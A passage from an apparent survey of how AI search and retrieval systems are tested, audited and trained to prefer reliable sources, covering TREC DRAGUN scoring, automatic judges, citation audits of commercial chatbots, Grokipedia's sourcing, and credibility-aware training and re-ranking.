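The assessors also wrote their own questions. Zhang found that the models' lists were less varied than the experts' and overlapped little with them. The same group of assessors still gave many of the models' questions high grades, and a question can be useful even if no expert thought of it. But a system whose questions seldom match the experts' will probably miss some of what experts find.

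A second task was to find documents that answered the questions. The best system usually put a useful document first or second in its results, and Zhang concludes that retrieval is no longer the main bottleneck. The design of the task favours that conclusion. The questions came from the systems' own entries, after GPT-4 had screened out unsuitable ones. The organisers also dropped 42 of the 300 questions the assessors had covered, because they had fewer than three useful documents or every system had a perfect score. Some of the dropped questions may have been data voids, where retrieval is hardest.

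### How DRAGUN scores a report

The following year, the track became DRAGUN, which Zhang, Smucker and Clarke describe in *Overview of the TREC 2025 DRAGUN Track*. Systems now had to write a report as well as questions. For each of 30 news articles, a system wrote up to 250 words on what a reader should know to judge the article's trustworthiness, without giving a verdict. It could cite only passages from a fixed collection of 11 million web documents.

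Three assessors researched each article independently on the open web and could take several hours to do it. Each wrote a rubric of questions with short answers, and one of the three merged the rubrics into a list of up to ten questions. A question is worth 4 points if readers "have to know" the answer, 2 if it is "good to know" and 1 if it is "nice to know".

An assessor then compares each report with the rubric. An answer that the report fully supports earns 1, a partly supported one earns 0.5, and a missing or contradicted one earns 0. Each question's points are the average of its answers' scores multiplied by the question's weight. The supportive score is the total points divided by the sum of the weights. The contradictory score works the same way, but counts only the answers that the report contradicts.

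Suppose the article is the newspaper story about Larkfield's migraine drug, "New pill halves migraines", and the assessors have written this invented rubric:

| Rubric question | Weight | Expected answers | What the report says | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How did the drug compare with a placebo? | 4 | (a) It was better by one day a month; (b) the difference could be chance | Gives (a) but not (b) | 4 × (1 + 0) ÷ 2 = 2 |
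| Who funded the trial? | 4 | Larkfield | Larkfield | 4 × 1 = 4 |
| What did earlier trials find? | 2 | A benefit of half a day a month | A benefit, with no size given | 2 × 0.5 = 1 |
| Is the trial peer-reviewed? | 1 | No, it is a preprint | Yes, a journal published it | 0 |

The weights add up to 11, so the supportive score is 7 ÷ 11, or 0.64. The false statement about the journal gives a contradictory score of 1 ÷ 11, or 0.09. DRAGUN ranks systems by the supportive score alone, so this report ranks no lower for inventing a journal than it would for leaving the question out. Using that score as a training reward would encourage guessing, so a developer who does this should subtract something for contradictions.

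The scores were low. Perplexity Deep Research wrote the best questions, with a score of 0.354 out of 1, while ChatGPT 5 Pro Deep Research scored 0.231. The organisers' baseline system, which used GPT-4.1, wrote the best reports, with an average supportive score of 0.230 and a contradictory score of 0.013.

No report could have scored close to 1, because the rubrics contain 18.4 answers on average, which leaves fewer than 14 words for each, and some answers appear nowhere in the document collection. The fixed collection lets researchers compare systems fairly and repeat the test years later. But it is a snapshot from around 2021, so it can't show how a system handles breaking news or a publisher that has since changed hands.

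Zhang and colleagues conclude that the reports' main problem is omissions, not factual errors, because so few statements contradicted the rubrics. The totals support this: across all the systems, 86.4% of the expected answers were missing from the reports and only 0.8% were contradicted. But among the answers that the reports did address, about 6% were contradicted. The scoring also ignores mistakes on subjects outside the rubric and doesn't check whether the cited passages support the report, so a system could earn full marks with irrelevant citations.

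### What the rubrics treat as true

The organisers' sample rubric for an article in *The Verge*, a technology news site, includes the question "What is The Verge?", labelled "have to know". One of the three expected answers, about the site's location and owner, comes from Wikipedia. The other two come from the rating service MBFC, which rates the site "left-center" with high factual reporting and credibility, and reports that it had no failed fact checks in the past five years.

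Two-thirds of the points for that question therefore go to a report that agrees with MBFC. A system that looked up the rating would get them easily, while one that checked twenty of the site's articles and reported its own findings might not. If the rating were wrong, the second system would be more useful but still score lower. To that extent, the test measures whether a system reaches the same conclusions as people who consult the same reference works.

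Other parts of the rubrics are better grounded. The instructions for assessors include a longer sample, about an opinion piece arguing that the media wrongly blamed climate change for Canadian wildfires. One question is whether wildfires in Canada have declined since 1980, as the author claims. The expected answer is that there are fewer fires but they burn a larger area. Readers can check this against fire records whatever they think of the publisher. Another question, "What is the Environmental Protection Agency?", has a weight of 4, the same as the wildfire question, though few American readers would need the answer to judge the article.

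A system that filters evidence by site ratings can end up treating an unrated site as if it were the worst on the list. *From Questions to Trust Reports* (Alwasiak, Ateia and colleagues, 2026) describes a DRAGUN entry that chose its evidence with the combined news ratings that Lin and colleagues had published. It kept up to three documents per question, each from a site rated at least 0.7, and gave every unlisted site a rating of 0. The entry's reports averaged 0.078 and scored zero on nine of the 30 articles. The filter may not have caused the low scores, since the team used a small model and ran out of time to finish the system.

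### Using a model as the grader

Human grading is too slow for a developer who wants to test a new version of a system every week, so the organisers built an automatic judge. *Resources for Automated Evaluation of Assistive RAG Systems* (Zhang, Smucker and Clarke, 2026) compares it with the human assessors. The judge uses OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, which is given the rubrics, the assessors' instructions and some graded examples. On one graphics card, the judge graded 780 reports and 77,880 pairs of questions in about 13 hours.

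The judge ranked the systems in nearly the same order as the assessors did. Their agreement, measured by Kendall's tau, was 0.872 for reports and 0.678 for questions. Tau is the share of pairs of systems that two rankings put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. If there were no ties, the judge and the assessors would have ordered about 94% of pairs the same way for reports and 84% for questions.

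The figure for reports probably overstates how well the judge performs. Five of the 26 entries it ranked came from a team whose systems often printed their instructions instead of a report, and all five scored 0.005. About a third of all the pairs compare one of these five with a working system, and almost any judge would get those right. A developer choosing between two good versions of a system needs the judge to be accurate on much closer pairs.

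The judge was also less reliable on individual answers. It gave the same label as the assessors 86.7% of the time, but "missing" was the right label for about 86% of the answers, so a judge that always chose it would have agreed about as often. Cohen's kappa, which allows for this, was 0.50. Errors on single answers can cancel out over 30 articles, so the overall ranking can be good even when the labels are mediocre. Those errors would matter more in training, where a model might learn from the grade of each report.

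### Writing a profile of an outlet

A more direct test of lateral reading is to ask a model for a short profile of a publisher, covering its owner, funders, political leaning and failed fact-checks. Schlichtkrull (2024), in *Generating Media Background Checks for Automated Source Critical Reasoning*, collected 6,709 such profiles from MBFC and removed the ratings. Models then wrote their own profiles, either from memory or using Google results that excluded MBFC and any site linking to it.

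GPT-3.5 recovered 22.7% of the facts in MBFC's profiles from memory and 26.1% with search. Llama 3 8B went from 24.4% to 25.1%. These gains of 3.4 and 0.7 percentage points are small, though Schlichtkrull's abstract describes the improvement as great. The scoring was also noisy, since MBFC's profiles scored only 84.1% when compared with themselves. Both models are now very old, and a current agent that chose its own searches would probably find much more than these models did with a fixed list of seven searches.

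Even incomplete profiles seemed to help. Eleven language technology researchers compared pairs of answers written by GPT-4. Both answers in a pair used the same single web page, but GPT-4 was given a profile of the page's publisher for only one of them. The researchers preferred the answer written with the profile in 165 of 220 comparisons and the other in 26. They also rated the answers written with profiles less misleading, at an average of 1.57 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.58 for the others. But when asked which answer gave a better understanding of the topic, they chose the one written with the profile 69 times and the other 56 times, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

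The participants judged how the answers came across, not whether their own beliefs became more accurate. An answer that warns about its source may seem more trustworthy even if the warning is undeserved. Schlichtkrull also acknowledges that the profiles have the same regress problem as lateral reading.

### Recognising authority and being right

*AuthorityBench* (Yao, Zhang and Bi, 2026) tests whether models can recognise authority and whether doing so makes their answers more accurate. Its first dataset has 10,000 websites, labelled with Google's old PageRank scores, which rate a site highly if many other highly rated sites link to it. The second has 22,000 basketball players, films and songs, labelled by how many language editions of Wikipedia have an article about them. That count measures fame, which is a poor guide to reliability.

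Qwen3-32B was the best of the five small open models. When it saw only websites' addresses, its rankings had a correlation of 0.75 with PageRank. When it also read text from the pages, the correlation fell to 0.70. Yao and colleagues suggest that the text distracts models with style and fluency. But on pairs of websites with similar PageRank scores, the text raised the model's accuracy from 37% to 73%. An accuracy of 37% is worse than chance, which suggests that the model used a different measure of authority from PageRank when it saw only the addresses.

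PageRank is a doubtful standard for grading models. In the dataset, Spotify's website scores 0 and the education department of Xinjiang, a region of China, scores 2. Qwen3-32B gave the department a 9, and Yao and colleagues prefer the model's score because the department is the official source on its own work. But when models rated social media sites above their PageRank scores, Yao and colleagues counted this as a bias. Both judgements are reasonable, but they rely on a different idea of authority from the one PageRank measures.

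The third dataset is the most useful because its questions have known correct answers. It contains 120 yes-or-no questions about medicine, science and current affairs, each with ten web pages from a deliberate mix of high- and low-ranked sites. A model scored the pages by one of three criteria, kept the top one, three or five, and answered from those. The table shows its accuracy when it kept only one page.

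| Model | All ten pages | Most relevant page | Most useful page | Page with the most authoritative address |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 53.3% | 48.3% | 51.7% | 66.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | 58.3% | 51.7% | 60.0% | 76.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 55.0% | 63.3% | 65.0% | 70.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 50.8% | 37.5% | 49.2% | 64.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.5% | 42.5% | 51.7% | 63.3% |

With only 120 questions, each figure has a margin of error of eight or nine points, but choosing sources by authority worked best for all five models. This is some of the most direct evidence that preferring authoritative sources can make answers more accurate. Choosing by relevance made four of the five models less accurate, perhaps because misleading pages often closely match a question's wording.

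The size of the gain depends on the mix of pages. Yao and colleagues chose subjects on which weak sources often give plausible wrong answers, and made sure such sources were present. *ConflictScore* (2026) reports a much smaller gain on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. The score of the open model gpt-oss-20b rose from 85.03 to 85.19 when a model first assessed how trustworthy the retrieved documents were. Gpt-oss-20b had less room to improve, and the documents may have included fewer untrustworthy ones.

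A test can also reward deference to reputable sources. *What Counts as Evidence?* (2026), which uses fictional scenarios to measure how models respond to conflicting evidence, warns that sensitivity to signs of credibility does not measure factual correctness. In the SMeL Test, the better source is always right, so a model loses no points for never questioning *Britannica*.

A better test would include cases in which the reputable source is wrong and the model can find out. Suppose a respected newspaper and an unknown blog disagree on 100 facts invented for the test. The newspaper is right about 90 of them, and for the other ten the blog links to a court record that proves its version. A model that always follows the newspaper would score 90, while one that also checks the court records could score 100.

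## Checking which sources deployed systems cite

An audit, unlike a controlled test, examines the answers a working system gives after searching the live web. It can show how often the system cites weak sources in practice and which good ones it misses. But the auditor has no answer key and must judge each source individually. The results also apply only to the system as it was set up at the time.

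### From live answers to failure rates

An auditor first collects questions like those that users ask, and records each answer along with the date, the model's version and its instructions. The auditor then tries to open every link, which often fails. Seo and colleagues audited ten models in *Verified Misguidance* (May 2026) and could retrieve only 58% of the 396,670 pages that the models cited, partly because many forums and question-and-answer sites blocked their software. They argue that the models' true failure rates are therefore higher than those they report. This is plausible for the rate of citing unsuitable sources, since many of the missing pages were forum posts. But nobody knows whether the models distorted the missing pages more often than the others.

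Depending on the model, between 2.1% and 15.5% of citations led to pages that were no longer available. One answer cited a national climate assessment on a US government website that had closed months earlier. Google's Gemini has a developer interface that returns redirect links instead of the pages' own addresses. Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, could not trace these links automatically, so they learned less about Gemini's sources than about those of other chatbots.

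After opening the cited page, the auditor judges separately whether it supports the claim and whether it is reliable, because the two failures need different remedies. The model needs to read more carefully if it distorts good pages, and to find better pages if it accurately repeats bad ones.

The auditor should then report failures both per citation and per answer. If 5% of citations are bad and scattered at random, about 40% of answers with ten citations will contain at least one. The rate per citation is fairer for comparing systems, because a system that cites more has more chances to fail, but the rate per answer is closer to what users experience. In the audit by Seo and colleagues, 13.1% of Claude Sonnet's citations distorted their source, but 62.9% of its answers contained at least one that did, because it averaged 12.7 citations per answer. When the researchers also counted unsuitable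 and mismatched sources, the share of answers with at least one failure ranged from 71% for Claude Haiku to 96% for a Grok model.

The auditor also needs to report what share of answers cite nothing, which was 7% in this audit. Otherwise a system could improve its score by leaving out citations.

### Iceland's EU information service

*Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* audits Evrópuvefur, a University of Iceland service that answers the public's questions about the European Union. The university was preparing to relaunch the service before a referendum on 29 August 2026 on whether Iceland should resume talks about joining the EU. The audit compared two ways of answering questions with Google's Gemini models. One searched the web, and the other used only the service's own archive of about 670 articles, which experts wrote between 2011 and 2013.

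The service had no current users, so the researchers used a model to write 287 questions based on the public debate. The system answered each one in both modes. Five reviewers evaluated 449 of the 574 answers, 187 from web search and 262 from the archive. They gave each answer a yes or no on seven points: whether it answered the question, was accurate, used relevant sources, contained no invented content, kept to a suitable scope, read well in Icelandic, and was publishable with minor edits. They could also flag any source they considered unfit.

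The reviewers flagged at least one source in 65 of the 187 web answers, or 35%. They flagged about 10% of the sources cited in those answers. Of the 110 flags, 87 were for untrustworthy sources and 23 for irrelevant ones. In their comments, the reviewers most often objected that an outlet was partisan, that a page was an opinion piece, or that the answer cited a secondary report when the original was available.

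A system that rates whole websites would miss some of these problems. Reviewers flagged Vísir, a mainstream news site, eight times. Every complaint about its trustworthiness concerned an opinion piece by a member of the public.

The table shows how often web answers passed six of the seven points, depending on whether a reviewer had flagged a source.

| Point | Answers with a flagged source | Other web answers |
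|---|---|---|
| Answers the question | 90% | 93% |
| Keeps to a suitable scope | 90% | 95% |
| Contains no invented content | 84% | 92% |
| Reads well in Icelandic | 73% | 83% |
| Uses relevant sources | 33% | 81% |
| Publishable with minor edits | 47% | 81% |

The differences in the first four rows could be due to chance, so the researchers conclude that readers can't judge an answer's sources by how well it reads. With so few flagged answers, the study could have missed a modest difference, and the flagged answers did slightly worse on all four criteria. Still, most flagged answers met each criterion, so a reader could not have identified them by their fluency or relevance. The reviewers were much less willing to publish the flagged answers, but they scored each answer and flagged its sources at the same time, so they may have been reacting to the bad source itself.

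The archive was safer but often lacked the information needed to answer the question. Reviewers judged that answers based on the archive addressed the question 48.5% of the time, compared with 91.5% for web search. In 87% of the failures, the system responded that the archive didn't contain enough information. The rubric counts this as a failure, though for a public service it is better than a guess. When answers based on the archive addressed the question, reviewers considered them publishable 87% of the time, compared with 72% for web search. Part of that lead may be because those answers covered a different, perhaps easier, set of questions.

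The study's evidence on reliability is weaker than its headline figure of 35% suggests. The reviewers were social science students with a background in European affairs, not experienced editors or librarians. Only 82 of the 449 answers were scored by more than one reviewer, and two reviewers independently flagged a source in just six of those. The 35% is the share of answers in which at least one reviewer objected to a source, and another reviewer might often have disagreed.

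The reviewers also had different options in the two modes. They could flag web pages as untrustworthy or irrelevant, but archive articles only as outdated. They flagged a source in 6% of the archive answers, but that figure isn't comparable with the 35% because the two measure different problems.

### What a list of trusted sites changed

The system's web-search instructions already included a list of trusted sites to prefer and a direction to avoid blogs, opinion columns and partisan outlets. To measure the list's effect, the researchers put the 287 questions to Gemini 3 Pro twice more, once with the list and once without it. Listed sites made up 21% of 1,183 citations with the list and 12% of 1,330 without it.

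The list nearly doubled the share, but almost four in five citations still went elsewhere. Those citations weren't necessarily bad, since nobody reviewed them and a site can be trustworthy without being on the list. But writing a preference into the instructions is a weak way to control what a model cites. Developers can instead enforce a list with software, as Anthropic's search tool allows, though a short list would then limit the system much as the archive did.

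The outlets cited also changed unexpectedly in the experiment. In its original 287 web answers, the system never cited RÚV, Iceland's public broadcaster and most widely used news source, but drew heavily on Útvarp Saga, the outlet that reviewers flagged most. In the experiment, the same model with almost the same instructions cited RÚV 50 times and Útvarp Saga 10 times, whether or not it had the list.

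The researchers did the two runs a few days apart and collected citations differently in each. In the experiment, the model had to return its citations in a fixed format, and the researchers traced redirect links to their final pages. For the original answers, they used the reference lists the model had written. Part of the change could therefore come from how they counted citations, and part from the model or the search results. The researchers conclude that a system's sources depend on its whole setup, so a developer should repeat an audit even after a change as minor as a new output format.

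### Is it the model or the search engine?

Seo and colleagues found that models from the same company cite similar kinds of source. Differences between companies accounted for 96% of the variation between models in how suitable their sources were, and 88% in how faithfully they represented those sources. Larger models did little better than smaller ones from the same company. The researchers think the companies' search systems matter more than the models do. They may be right, but models from one company also have similar training, so this comparison can't separate the effect of search from that of training.

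A difference in sources can be hard for a user to notice when the answers agree. On one question about vitamin A in fish oil, all ten models reached the same conclusion, but Anthropic's models cited the US National Institutes of Health, while Google's and Perplexity's cited marketing blogs. Overall, blogs and social media supplied 29% of the citations and company websites 21%, compared with 17.5% for official institutions and 9% for research. Unsuitable sources were nearly twice as common on high-stakes subjects such as medicine and finance, partly because the grading table sets a stricter standard for those subjects.

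*SourceBench* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of search more directly by connecting two DeepSeek models to two different search tools. With the better tool, the sources cited by the model that didn't reason before answering scored about six points higher out of 100, while the reasoning model's sources scored about two points lower. On one shopping question, the reasoning model detected that the weaker tool's results didn't account for some of the buyer's requirements, and it searched again. So the search tool matters, but a model that checks the search results may be able to compensate for a poor tool.

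The main SourceBench test used 100 questions, including shopping queries, factual puzzles and debates, and collected 3,996 sources from 12 systems. The systems were eight language models, three AI search tools and ordinary Google search. A model graded each page from 1 to 5 on eight qualities: relevance, factual accuracy, neutrality, freshness, the accountability of its author, the accountability of its owner, the site's reputation, and the clarity of its layout. Each of the first three counts 1.5 times as much as each of the others.

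GPT-5 came first with 89.1 out of 100, and Grok 4.1 Fast second with 83.4. The other ten systems scored between 78.3 and 81.8, with Google search in the middle. Differences that small mean little. Two graduate students graded only 45 pages by hand, and a model graded the rest. The researchers used the same 45 pages to tune the model and to test it. Its average error was between 0.37 and 0.91 points on the five-point scale, depending on which quality it was grading. One of the researchers is affiliated with Gensee, the company whose search tool came third.

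SourceBench measures how useful a page is to someone checking an answer, which is broader than reliability. Layout accounts for about a tenth of the score, so intrusive advertisements can lower an accurate page's score. The test also doesn't check whether the answer matches the page. GPT-5 did well at choosing sources both on SourceBench and in the audit by Seo and colleagues. But GPT-5's main weakness in that audit was that it often misrepresented what those sources said, which SourceBench could not have detected.

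### Audits of news answers

News organisations have also run audits. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a report from the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered questions about the news. According to AIB's *AI assistants misrepresent news content, says major study*, 45% of the answers had at least one significant problem and 31% had serious problems with sourcing. The sourcing figure counts missing, misleading and incorrect attributions, so it is weak evidence of whether the cited outlets were reliable. EBU (2025) reports that Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, more than double the rate of any other assistant. The reviewers were professional journalists, which is a strength, but their employers compete with AI assistants for audiences.

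*NewsBench* (Wilde, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) is the best recent audit for comparing the sources that models cite with the accuracy of their answers. It tested the May 2026 versions of four commercial models with web search on 3,135 prompts about politics and current events. The source score depends on each source's type, such as an official document, a scholarly work or a personal post, and on whether a state controls the outlet. A separate AI judge extracted the factual claims from each answer and checked them, searching the web when necessary.

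| Model | Average source score (0 to 100) | Answers with no false claim | Share of claims judged false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81.5 | 58.9% | 4.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 78.8 | 75.4% | 3.1% |
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.5) | 74.3 | 91.1% | 0.9% |
| Grok 4.3 | 73.7 | 57.1% | 3.6% |

Claude cited the best sources, but 41% of its answers contained at least one false claim. ChatGPT cited weaker sources and made far fewer errors. Answer length explains some of the gap between the last two columns. Claude averaged 17 claims per answer, so even a small error rate per claim left many answers with at least one false claim.

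The accuracy ranking is less certain than it looks. The judge that checked the claims partly used GPT-5.5, the model ChatGPT was running, so it may have shared some of ChatGPT's mistakes and missed them. It also rejected many claims that human experts had accepted, although a senior fact-checker later found that 60% of those rejections were right or debatable. The experts agreed only moderately with one another, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.39, where 1 is perfect agreement.

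Four models are also too few to show that good sources don't improve accuracy. The models differ in many other ways, and their source scores are within eight points of one another. A better test would compare the sources cited in one model's correct and incorrect answers.

Suzgun and colleagues came closer to this by investigating why answers were wrong. Over 14 days in February 2026, they asked six chatbots 2,100 multiple-choice questions based on each day's BBC stories in six languages. The chatbots were right 88% of the time on average, and Gemini 3 Flash reached 95.6%. On a smaller set of questions, removing the answer options lowered accuracy by 16 to 17 percentage points. Chatbots that cited sources more often were not necessarily more accurate. GPT-5 cited at least one page in 98% of its answers but came fifth, with 85% correct.

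Three AI judges sorted the 1,497 errors by cause. In 39% of them, the chatbot found nothing relevant enough, and in 33% it relied on a source about the same subject that gave different details. It misread the right page in only 3%. Most of the errors therefore happened because the chatbot hadn't found a suitable source.

Accuracy was 79% in Hindi and 89% to 91% in the other languages. When answering Hindi questions, the chatbots cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi-language news outlet. One BBC Hindi article reported that Indians make up 7% of the world's merchant sailors, while English sources put the figure at 10% to 12%. The audit marked the English sources' figure wrong because it didn't match the article. This scoring is a fair test of whether a chatbot can find a particular report, but it doesn't establish which figure is right.

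An outlet can also be missing from a system's citations for reasons unrelated to its quality. Grok cited the BBC in 28.5% of its answers, and Claude never did. The BBC tells many AI companies' software not to read its site and has threatened legal action over copying. If a company respects those restrictions, its system will cite the BBC less, even if the system rates the BBC as highly reliable.

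### Judging Grokipedia by Wikipedia's list

Elon Musk's company xAI launched Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by its Grok models, in October 2025 as a rival to Wikipedia. For *What did Elon change?*, Triedman and Mantzarlis (2025) collected almost all of Grokipedia's 885,279 articles within three days of the launch. They used the ratings on Wikipedia's perennial sources list to compare the articles' citations with those in the matching English Wikipedia articles. Triedman works part-time for Wikimedia Enterprise, which sells access to Wikipedia's data, but the study was independent of it.

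| Measure | Wikipedia | Grokipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Citations to generally reliable sources | 12.7% | 7.7% |
| Citations to generally unreliable sources | 2.9% | 5.4% |
| Citations to blacklisted sources | 0.04% | 0.1% |
| Articles citing a blacklisted source | 0.6% | 5.5% |

Grokipedia cited about twice as many sources, which accounts for part of the ninefold difference in the last row. The articles it adapted from Wikipedia under licence were closer to the originals, but 11.7% of its other articles cited a blacklisted source, compared with 0.9% of the matching Wikipedia articles. Grokipedia cited the neo-Nazi forum Stormfront 42 times and the conspiracy site InfoWars 34 times, while Wikipedia cited neither.

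These figures show that Grokipedia doesn't follow Wikipedia's sourcing rules, but not that it is less accurate. Wikipedia's editors wrote the list and enforce it, so Wikipedia would score well on it even if the ratings were arbitrary. The list also leaves most citations in both encyclopedias unrated.

Triedman and Mantzarlis also compared Wikipedia and Grokipedia using the combined expert ratings of news sites that Lin and colleagues had published. Sites rated 0.6 or higher out of 1 received 27.4% of Wikipedia's citations and 21.3% of Grokipedia's. Sites rated 0.2 or lower received only 0.03% of Grokipedia's citations, but that was three times their share on Wikipedia. This is better evidence that Grokipedia's sources are worse, because Wikipedia's editors don't control those ratings. But the raters may share some of the editors' assumptions about good journalism.

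In *Epistemic Substitution*, Mehdizadeh, Khazaee and Hilbert (2026) had a model sort nearly 600,000 citations into eight types of source instead of rating their quality. The citations came from 1,000 pairs of Wikipedia and Grokipedia articles, collected in September 2026, on topics that are heavily edited on Wikipedia. News made up 43.5% of Wikipedia's citations and 30.9% of Grokipedia's. The share of academic sources was 2.7 times as large on Wikipedia, while the share of user-generated content, such as social media posts and personal blogs, was 4.9 times as large on Grokipedia.

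The academic result seems to contradict Triedman and Mantzarlis, who found 19 academic websites among the 100 that Grokipedia cited most and only two among Wikipedia's. The two studies used different samples and different methods of counting. Wikipedia's editors often cite a scholarly book through a link to Google Books or the Internet Archive. Mehdizadeh and colleagues classified the book itself, while a count of websites includes only the site that hosts it. An auditor who rates sources by web address can therefore reach the wrong conclusion about what an encyclopedia relies on.

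Triedman and Mantzarlis found that Grokipedia had 1,050 citations to user-shared conversations with Grok, the same family of models that writes the encyclopedia. The article on the Belgian politician Guy Verhofstadt cited a chat in which a user had asked Grok to dig up dirt on him. Readers don't need source ratings to see the problem, because Grok's earlier answer isn't independent evidence for what it later writes.

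Researchers could find out which encyclopedia is more accurate by collecting contradictory statements from their articles on the same subjects. Fact-checkers would then check each pair of statements against original records, without knowing which encyclopedia published which.

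## Training a model to prefer reliable sources

In the Icelandic audit, most citations went to other sites even when the instructions named trusted ones. A developer who wants a stronger preference for trusted sites has to build it into the system. Training text and fine-tuning examples shape what the model learns about sources. Search ranking determines which sources it reads, and the reward in reinforcement learning shapes how it uses them.

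### Filtering the training text

A language model first learns by predicting the next word in a huge collection of text, a stage called pretraining. For its first LLaMA model, Meta took 67% of this text from a public archive of English web pages, according to *LLaMA* (2023). Meta trained a simple classifier to distinguish pages that Wikipedia cites from random pages, and discarded every page that the classifier didn't label as a Wikipedia reference.

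Meta published few details of the classifier, so the developers of an open copy of the dataset had to reconstruct it. According to *RedPajama* (2024), they extracted 38 million web addresses from Wikipedia, downloaded 300,000 pages, and trained a classifier that looks only at individual words. They dropped pages that scored below 0.25, a cutoff that left about as much text as Meta had used, so 0.25 doesn't correspond to any particular level of reliability.

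The filter applies Wikipedia editors' choices to far more pages than they could read, but it learns only from the wording of the pages they chose. Its classifier uses individual words, so it can't identify a page's publisher or check whether the claims are right. It can therefore accept a fluent fabrication and reject an accurate page written in plain language. The filter also treats every citation as an endorsement, although editors sometimes cite a company's website only for the year the company was founded.

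Later filters used different training examples. *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data* (2026) lists the classifier for DCLM, a newer open dataset, among others. Its examples of good text came from OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of mostly AI-written answers, and from Explain Like I'm Five, a Reddit forum. These examples show clear explanation, which is an even weaker sign of reliability than being cited by Wikipedia.

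### Labelling text with its web address

A developer can also keep the pages and tell the model where each one came from. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) describes a method that puts each document's web address before its text. The last part of training omits the addresses so that the finished model can work without them. The method improved models with 600 million to 8 billion parameters.

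*URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) reports that a model trained on documents labelled with their web addresses needed 60 billion tokens (words or parts of words) to match ordinary training on 100 billion. Labelling documents with quality scores made no noticeable difference to training speed. *Beyond URLs* (2025) found that the site name and the rest of the address each contributed to the benefit.

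The model doesn't seem to need a recognisable source name. The first of these papers replaced addresses with meaningless codes and concluded that the labels mainly help by grouping documents from the same source. This grouping could help the model judge reliability. Without labels, a false claim and its correction are just two conflicting statements, but with them the model can learn that one site often makes claims that many others reject.

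However, pretraining rewards a model for predicting what each site says, mistakes included, with no signal about which site is right. Putting a medical journal's web address before a question can steer the trained model's writing, but the model may copy the journal's tone without its accuracy. Training speed and benchmark scores can't show whether source labels teach a model to trust reliable sites more. A better test would give models trained with and without these labels the same conflicting claims from good and bad sites, and compare which claims they treat as true.

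### Fine-tuning with raters and credibility labels

*EvidenceRL* (2026) traces the use of reinforcement learning to encourage citations back to OpenAI's WebGPT (2021) and DeepMind's GopherCite (2022). Both systems searched the web, quoted what they found, and learned from people's preferences between answers. WebGPT's raters mainly checked whether the quoted passages supported the answer, while GopherCite's judged whether the answer was plausible and whether its quotation supported it.

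Neither of GopherCite's questions covers whether the quoted page is trustworthy. GopherCite once answered that drinking Red Bull gives you wings, and quoted the company's slogan as evidence. OpenAI's researchers warned that a capable model could pick the sources raters would find most convincing, even if those sources misrepresented the evidence as a whole.

Credibility-aware generation addresses the omission by attaching a credibility label to each document. In 2024, Pan and colleagues fine-tuned models to treat documents differently according to these labels (described in Jiang, Yang and colleagues, *ReliableRAG*, 2026). Adila, Zhang and colleagues note in *CrEst* (2025) that human-written labels can improve answers considerably but are expensive to produce.

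Su, Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Multi-Channel Mitigation of Source-Trust Shortcuts in Fact-Checking RL Agents*, propose that a source's trust label should affect a model's confidence and its decision to search further, but that only the text of the evidence should determine its verdict. They tested this on 1,584 claims by swapping the "high" and "low" trust labels while leaving the evidence and the sites' names unchanged.

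Confidence and searching nearly always moved in the intended direction, but verdicts changed too. The swap altered 4% to 23% of confident verdicts across the Qwen3 models and settings tested, and 16% to 50% for Veri-R1, a fact-checking model. *Veri-R1* (2025) describes rewarding the model for retrieving the right evidence, but labels evidently still swayed it. Su and colleagues used their own prompt format, though, so Veri-R1 might do better in its usual setup.

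Ordinary reinforcement learning made the larger Qwen3 model more sensitive to labels, raising the share of altered verdicts from 10.5% to 15.0% in the main setting. The reward had no explicit term for trust, but every training claim paired with a low-trust source was false, so the model could have learned to treat the label as a clue to the answer.

The proposed rule is too strict when the evidence is only a source's word. If a reader learns that the source is unreliable, the claim becomes less likely to be true, and "not enough information" may become the right verdict. Most of the changed verdicts switched to or from that answer. For example, a model stopped supporting a claim about deportations when the reliability label on ice.gov, a US government site, changed from high to low. That would be sensible if the agency's figures really were unreliable.

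Switching between "supported" and "refuted" is harder to defend, but it can be an improvement, as one of the researchers' examples shows. The claim was that mourners hadn't practised social distancing at the funeral of the politician John Lewis. The evidence indicated that they had, yet the model classified the claim as "supported". When the label on a Facebook page in the evidence changed from low to high, the model correctly switched to "refuted". The test counts this switch as a failure because the text hadn't changed.

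### Re-ranking search results

A developer can apply a source standard by reordering the search results, without training the model. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon multiply each document's similarity to the query by a reliability prior, a number they assigned to the document's type of source. They chose these numbers by judgement rather than learning them from data.

The last column below shows how similar each type of document must be to the query to tie with a peer-reviewed paper whose similarity is 0.50. The highest possible similarity is 1.

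| Type of source | Prior | Similarity needed to tie |
|---|---|---|
| Peer-reviewed paper | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| Government | 0.90 | 0.53 |
| Established news | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| Organisation's report | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Blog | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| User-generated | 0.40 | Impossible |
| Unknown | 0.35 | Impossible |
| AI-generated | 0.30 | Impossible |

A forum post that exactly answers the question would therefore rank below a paper only loosely related to it. A developer could avoid this by dropping documents that aren't relevant enough before applying the priors. An unknown source ranks even lower than a forum post.

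The researchers tried their method on ten health questions and 120 documents, ten of which they had written to mislead. The share of the top five results that were relevant rose from 48% to 72%. But misleading documents still filled 14 of the 50 top-five places, down from 16, and became more common in the results for two questions. Misleading documents with falsely prestigious labels were harder to suppress.

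The system also adjusted its priors using feedback from an answer key. The priors for the four most trusted source types rose. The other four stayed the same because a type that never reached the top five received no feedback. On the live web, a good blog could stay at the bottom for the same reason.

CrEst, the method developed by Adila and colleagues, needs no source labels. It converts each document into a point in a mathematical space where texts with similar meanings are close together. It then assumes that there is an unseen true document and that the retrieved ones differ from it independently. For documents A, B and C, A's estimated squared distance from the truth is:

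½ × (AB + AC − BC)

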